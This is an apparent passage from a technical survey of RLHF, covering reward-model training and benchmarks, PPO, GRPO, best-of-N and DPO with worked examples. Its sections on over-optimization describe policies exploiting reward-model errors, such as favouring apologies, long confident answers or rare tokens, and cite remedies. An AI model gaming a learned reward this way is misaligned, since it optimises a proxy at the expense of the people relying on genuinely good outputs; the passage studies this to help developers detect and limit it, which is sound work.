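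Their method, BTPO, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. The model writes an assessment of one response, and the program then asks whether the response is good and reads off the probability of "Yes". Let $q(y)$ be that probability, averaged over the assessments that the model might write. The chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{q(y)}{q(y)+q(y')}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $\ln q(y)$. If two assessments of C lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two of B with 0.5 and 0.3, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, and C beats B with probability 0.67.

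For a recorded win of $y^w$ over $y^l$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{q(y^l)}{q(y^w)+q(y^l)}\,\big(\nabla \ln q(y^w) - \nabla \ln q(y^l)\big)$$

The fraction is again $1-p$, here 0.33, so pairs that the model gets wrong count more. Within each response, an assessment's influence is proportional to the probability of "Yes" that followed it, so C's two assessments get shares of 0.56 and 0.44. Training makes "Yes", and the assessments that lead to it, more probable for the preferred response and less probable for the rejected one. The experiments used four assessments per response, so the averages were rough estimates.

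The table gives the percentage of test pairs in the right order for models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Assess both together, answer-key training | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Assess each alone, answer-key training | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

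In the detailed results for four language models, BTPO beat the standard reward model in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points. The smaller gains could be due to chance, since each test set had only about 800 to 1,000 pairs. For one Qwen model, the paper gives two different mathematics scores, 85.4% and 87.6%.

The comparison may understate the answer-key methods, which had no preliminary training on the required output format. The researchers attribute scores below 50% mostly to formatting errors, and they raised those scores to 50%. BTPO avoids this problem by reading a probability. Better evidence for its loss comes from a test with a smaller Llama model, where removing only the factor $1-p$ cut accuracy on mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%. Training the assessments also seems to matter, since a standard reward model's accuracy rose by less than a point when it received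 assessments from an untrained Llama.

The model can give poor reasons even when its verdict is correct. In another of the paper's examples, it picks the better answer about making cappuccino, but under harmlessness it lists as a flaw that the answer omits the ratio of coffee to milk. Writing up to 1,000 tokens per response is also much slower than computing one number.

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate steps that aren't written text. Its network estimates from the prompt how much each of several objectives, such as honesty or helpfulness, matters, estimates separate features of the response, and combines the two into a reward. Both estimates are probability distributions, and the training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for moving them far from a fixed starting distribution. On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 88.98% for a standard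 reward model to 92.36%. On the safety part of an older benchmark, it rose from 76.66% to 85.41%.

GPT-4 produced the ratings in VRM's training data, although the paper presents VRM as capturing authentic human preferences. It is also unclear whether the network learns how much each objective matters to people. The training target for an objective's importance comes from how well the preferred response scored on it, not from how much it mattered to people, and removing that target hardly changed accuracy. The paper's theoretical bound on the error is also weak support. It includes a term of roughly $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the average KL penalty per comparison, that does not vanish with more data. If $K$ is 2 or more, the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

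### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs left out of training. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a public benchmark, with pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model detects small errors and scores answers without favoring polished style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces figures that show a large improvement on RM-Bench's hardest level. An early Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3%, about the same as guessing, and a later one of the same size, trained with a set of 40 million pairs, scored 93.5%.

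RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the good response above each bad one will pick the good response out of four only 73% of the time.

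Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the 2025 results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic responses but 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5% but had the highest score on mathematics, 89.8%. Newer language models have since replaced several of those tested.

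One part of the benchmark, Ties, covers questions with several correct answers. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model that scores them 3 and 1, and "brown" 0.8, ranks both correct answers above the wrong one. But training on these rewards would push the policy to prefer "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over "brown". The Ties score therefore also measures whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties because its judges must choose a single best response, so its averages are not comparable with those above.

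### Ordering the policy's own responses

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be misleading if the policy produces a different mix of responses. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks B and C above A but wrongly ranks B above C, so it gets two of the three pairs right. If the starting policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model is right on 81% of the pairs of different responses drawn from that policy, because most of them include A. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, its accuracy falls to 24%, because most pairs now contain B and C.

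Tests with many responses per prompt come closer to this use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations as having 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each and labels from checkable answers. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses per prompt and used each of 113 reward models to choose the best. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, at least with that language model.

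### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less reliably. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that very low scores on RewardBench 2 predicted poor results, but well-matched reward models scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% produced policies of similar quality.

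Part of the explanation may be the variance of the rewards across responses drawn from the policy for a given prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that when this variance is low, training is slow however accurate the reward model is.

The reason is easy to see for a policy with one adjustable score per response, where a response's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Let $\bar r$ be the average learned reward under the policy. The slope of $\bar r$ with respect to the score of $y$ is $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$, so the squared length of the gradient is

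$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance. If it is close to zero, so is the gradient.

The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1, without a KL penalty, for three reward models. Each step begins from the earlier starting policy for A, B and C, which has an average true reward of 0.7. The first two reward models both order the responses perfectly, but one gives them 0, 1 and 2, and the other 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The third has a wide spread but puts B above C.

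| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Average true reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 0.0061 | 0.72 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The two accurate reward models have the same benchmark score, but the first improves the policy about ten times as much. Even the inaccurate model does better than the accurate one with narrow rewards. This advantage would not last, because with enough steps the inaccurate model would lead the policy to always produce B, while the model with narrow rewards would lead it to C. In practice, training stops long before the policy reaches either limit.

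Multiplying the narrow rewards by ten would completely fix the problem in this example, but it works less well when the spread is narrow for some prompts and wide for others. Some algorithms instead divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. This would remove the difference between the first two rows, but trivial differences between equally good responses would then count as much as real ones.

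The variance also depends on the policy. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it falls from 0.61 to 0.05 if the policy already produces C 98% of the time and splits the rest equally. Razin and colleagues conclude that the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another, so benchmarks that ignore the policy have a basic limitation. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory.

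Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Results also dropped when the two had trained on different kinds of prompts. Low variance could be one cause, though the experiment didn't isolate it. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

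## Training a language model against a learned reward

After fitting a reward model, developers train the policy to earn a higher average learned reward while staying near the reference model. One objective covers both aims. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average learned reward and the second is the KL penalty. Beta sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence (the nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). In the running example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model has $J = 0.7$. With beta at 1, a policy that always produces C has $J = 2 - 1.609 = 0.39$, which is worse than leaving the reference model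 untrained.

### The best policy for a given beta

The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the same formula appears in the theory of human choice, where the penalty can represent a limited capacity to process information.

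With beta at 1, the three probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.478 before rescaling. Dividing each by their sum, 2.793, gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| Beta | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

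A strong penalty preserves the reference model's flaws as well as its strengths. With beta at 4, the worst response, A, is still the most likely. The reference model's odds of C over A are 0.4, and the optimum multiplies them by $e^{2/\beta}$, so C becomes more likely than A only when beta is below about 2.2.

Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, and the scale of the reward depends on how noisy the labelers were. The same beta can therefore be a tight limit with one reward model and a loose one with another.

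### Why text needs training instead of a formula

Zeng and colleagues note that computing $Z$ would require scoring every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{511}$ sequences of 100 tokens.

A program can approximate the optimal policy by drawing many responses from the reference model, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and picking one at random by weight. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does this with 8,192 responses per prompt as an idealised version of reinforcement learning. The method works for research but takes a lot of compute to repeat for every user request. It also can't find responses outside the sample. If the reference model writes the best response once in a million attempts, 8,192 attempts will miss it more than 99% of the time. Training avoids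 both problems by changing the model's weights a little at a time, so that later samples come from a better policy.

### One policy-gradient update

The standard way to do this is the policy gradient. Stiennon and colleagues put the KL penalty inside the reward of each response:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The gradient of the objective is then an average over the policy's own responses:

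$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$ turns a sum over all possible responses into an average, which a program can estimate from a few samples. The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. It doesn't change the average because the probabilities always sum to one.

An update starts when the program draws a prompt and the policy writes a response, say C. The reward model scores C at 2, and the penalty is zero because the policy still equals the reference model. The program subtracts a baseline of 0.7, the policy's average reward, to get an advantage of 1.3. It then moves the weights in the direction that makes C more probable, by an amount proportional to the advantage. For a policy with one adjustable score per response and a step size of 0.1, the probabilities of A,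 B and C go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.479, 0.295 and 0.227. If the policy had written A, the advantage would have been −0.7 and the step would have made A less probable.

The baseline reduces noise. Without it, rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would make every update strongly increase the probability of whatever the policy wrote, even A. C's advantage would show only in the average of very many updates.

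The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. With a beta of 1, it takes 0.69 off C's reward once C's probability has doubled to 0.4. Training settles when no response has an advantage over the others. At the optimum for a beta of 1, A, B and C all have a penalised reward of 1.03.

This simple update has a weakness because $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens. If C contains nine good sentences and one false one, the update makes the false sentence more probable too.

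### PPO and GRPO

Writing responses is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, and further updates on it become less and less reliable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, deals with this by clipping. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises the average of

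$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.5. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.6. If the advantage is negative, it stops improving once the probability falls to 0.4. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

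PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. PPO uses these predictions as a baseline that changes within the response. If the predicted reward drops when the policy writes a false sentence, the tokens in that sentence get a low advantage even if the whole response receives a high reward. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network separate from the policy because its early updates could otherwise damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. They initialised it with the reward model's weights.

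PPO therefore needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summary model this way took about 320 GPU-days. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy, to save computing power and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward is the baseline. If four responses have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 0.75. GRPO usually divides the differences from the average by the rewards' standard deviation, here 0.83, which gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in the highest-reward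 response is reinforced along with the rest of it. If all the responses to a prompt have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model but leaves the policy's weights alone. Drawing three responses and keeping the best gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. The average reward is 1.36 at a divergence of 0.36 nats, close to what the optimal policy achieves with beta at 1. In general, if no two samples tie, the divergence is

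$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model grows very slowly with N. Four samples give 0.64 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. Best-of-N is easy to set up and unlikely to move the policy too far, but the developer pays for N responses every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning costs more at first and can move the policy much further, which can make its responses better or worse.

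### The first large results

Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Labelers rated overall quality on a seven-point scale and gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model, compared with 20% for a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations and 23% for the human summaries. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred the PPO model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Without further training, the model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

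Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO on 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model supplied the rewards. People usually quote the result that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same demonstrations but not from comparisons. This second result is more useful for judging the method because it comes closer to isolating the effect of this stage of training.

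In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. PPO made the model worse at some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding a third term to the objective, which raises the probability of pretraining text, greatly reduced these declines, and labelers liked the model's answers about as much as before.

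### When the learned reward and the true reward part ways

A policy that maximises a learned reward will also exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose the reference model produces such a response, F, once in a thousand attempts, and that F has a true reward of −1 but the reward model gives it 5. The optimal policies are then as follows.

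| Beta | Probability of F | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.76 | 0.06 |

At first both averages rise, because most of the extra probability goes to C. Then F comes to hold most of the probability, and the learned reward climbs while the true reward collapses, which is called over-optimization. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the reference model's own responses would do little to reveal this problem, since F hardly ever appears among them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in real training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and decline. Its examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly.

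Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the labelers' preference fell as the predicted preference rose.

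### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve many times with human labels is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

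With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c \ln d)$$

Here $a$ describes the early gain and $c$ the later damage, with separate values for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Both formulas are empirical, and the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

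Optimizing against larger proxies did less damage, and $c$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold rewards were much more similar at the same proxy reward.

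Ordinary noise can't explain the decline in the gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy and keeps rising as long as the proxy does. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about responses unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that keeps rewarding longer responses well after extra length has stopped helping.

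The main weakness of this design is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The gold model had the same architecture as the proxies and labeled every pair without noise. People also sometimes choose responses that only look good, and the design cannot measure that because it treats the gold model as the truth.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The gold score also rises and then falls when the reward doesn't come from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement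 learning also fits methods like DPO.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed divergence. The idea is that finding the best of many random candidates gets harder quickly. With normally distributed rewards, the best of $m$ candidates is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ candidates. If the constants are ignored, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. The formula also suggests that a developer should allow more divergence as the data grow, roughly in line with $\ln M$.

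They tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. But plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to a thousand, with 300 pairs for each, so the benefit could have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The theory predicts a plateau rather than a fall because its proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, which real reward models are not.

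*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) supports the finding that larger reward models produce better policies, even when the reward model is larger than the policy. It also found that reward models that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on fixed test pairs but usually produced worse policies than those that answered directly. Some partly trained reward models gave better training signals than the finished ones.

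### Remedies

The KL penalty is the most common protection, but it may do less than people expect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, which had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Still, it makes sense, because the penalty measures only how far the model moves, whether towards C or towards F.

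Collecting new comparisons from the current policy addresses the cause, because labelers then see F and reject it. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $c\,d \ln k$ to the final gold reward, if $a$ and $c$ stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then add as much reward as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues that fit this pattern. Retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the last.

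Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules for combining their scores are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average is taken over the reward models. With a very large beta, the formula gives their mean score, and with a very small beta, it gives their lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus a penalty for variance. If three models score F at 5, 4 and 0 and all score C at 2, F has the higher mean, 3 compared with 2. With beta at 1, the formula gives F 1.07 and C 2, so C ranks higher.

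This works only if the models make different mistakes. Three models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to reward apologies, and then they will all give F a high score. A 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that take less, such as several output layers on one shared network, or a single model whose weights are the average of several others.

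*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response's features are far from those of the supervised model's typical responses. This would penalise F if its features are unusual, but it would also penalise a response that is unusual because it is better. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference during training on fixed data can even make it exploit the reward model more during later reinforcement learning.

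A developer cannot tell from any of these methods when the true reward has peaked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts. Running these tests during training as well would be better, since the best policy may come from the middle of the run.

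## Direct preference optimization

PPO requires four networks and newly generated responses throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains toward the same optimal policy with a single loss on the recorded comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the normalizing term $Z$, which makes the formula for the optimal policy impractical, cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

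### Deriving the loss

1. Start with the optimal policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$.

2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

3. Insert this into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels:

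$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Then look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w \mid x_i)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l \mid x_i)}\right)$$

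This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with a different formula for the reward. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \ln\,(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the implicit reward, and it is positive for responses that training has made more probable.

We can check this on responses A, B and C. With beta at 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the reference model. The implicit rewards are the logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities, which are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. They increase by 1 from A to B and from B to C, as the true rewards do. Each implicit reward is $\ln Z$, or 1.027, below the true one.

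Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form doesn't restrict the rewards a fully flexible policy can represent. Preferences determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant, and the implicit reward uses the one constant that makes $Z$ equal 1.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

$$-\,\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^w)\big)\;\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)\big]$$

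The bracketed term gives the direction that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor in front of it is the same weight $1-p$ as before, now computed from the implicit rewards, and $\beta$ scales the whole step.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the weight is 0.5. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, and beta and the step size are both 1, a recorded win for C over A adds 0.5 to C's score and subtracts 0.5 from A's. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. The implicit reward gap between C and A is now 1, so the weight on the next win for C over A falls to 0.27.

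The weight also makes training stop. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C beats A 88% of the time. Once the implicit gap reaches 2, each win for C pushes the gap up with a weight of 0.12, and each loss pushes it down with a weight of 0.88. Because C wins more often than it loses in the same proportion, the pushes cancel on average. Without the weight, wins and losses would count equally, and the gap would grow forever. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

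Beta also determines how far the policy must move to represent a given reward gap. For a gap of 2, the policy must multiply the odds of C over A by 1.65 when beta is 4, and by about 485 million when beta is 0.1.

The loss takes a few lines of code and needs four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. In *Lecture 6* of the RLHF Book's course, Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

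### The experiments of 2023

The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a classifier that recognised positive reviews served as the true reward. The researchers trained 22 policies with different methods and settings, then compared each policy's reward with its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every divergence, beating even PPO runs that used the classifier itself as their reward. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen well short of the best available policy.

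The summarization experiments used GPT-J, trained on the Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it didn't. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human summaries and PPO won 26%.

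The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence about PPO. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 170,000 conversations did about as well as picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a substitute for PPO.

Lambert recalls that people did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about autumn 2023. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular, because few groups outside the large companies had gotten reinforcement learning from human feedback running. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used DPO after supervised training. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with more engineers can get higher performance from other methods.

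### What equivalence requires

The two routes are equivalent if minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then finding the best policy for that reward and beta. The usual argument for equivalence assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can express the optimum, that there is enough data, and that training finds the minimum of each loss.

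DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model both need the Bradley–Terry assumption to produce the right policy, but they can agree with each other without it. If preferences run in a cycle, for example, a reward model with a free number for each response will find the closest Bradley–Terry fit. A fully flexible policy can express the same fit through its implicit rewards, and its loss is the same, so DPO will find that fit too and both methods will have the same error.

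### A policy that cannot express the optimum

A more serious problem is that a language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can represent only some policies and only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the policy can't express the true reward, DPO finds a KL projection, as a Bradley–Terry model does when fitted to choices that no rewards explain. The result again depends on which pairs are common in the data.

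Their example has three responses with the same reward gaps as A, B and C, and a policy that starts by giving each a probability of one third. The policy has a single weight, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. Raising $\theta$ above zero makes B more probable than A and C less probable, and lowering it below zero does the opposite, so no value makes both B and C more probable than A.

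Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, and B wins 73% of them. DPO can match this only by setting $\beta\theta$ to about 1, which makes C less probable. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Best for the true reward and KL penalty | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
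| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

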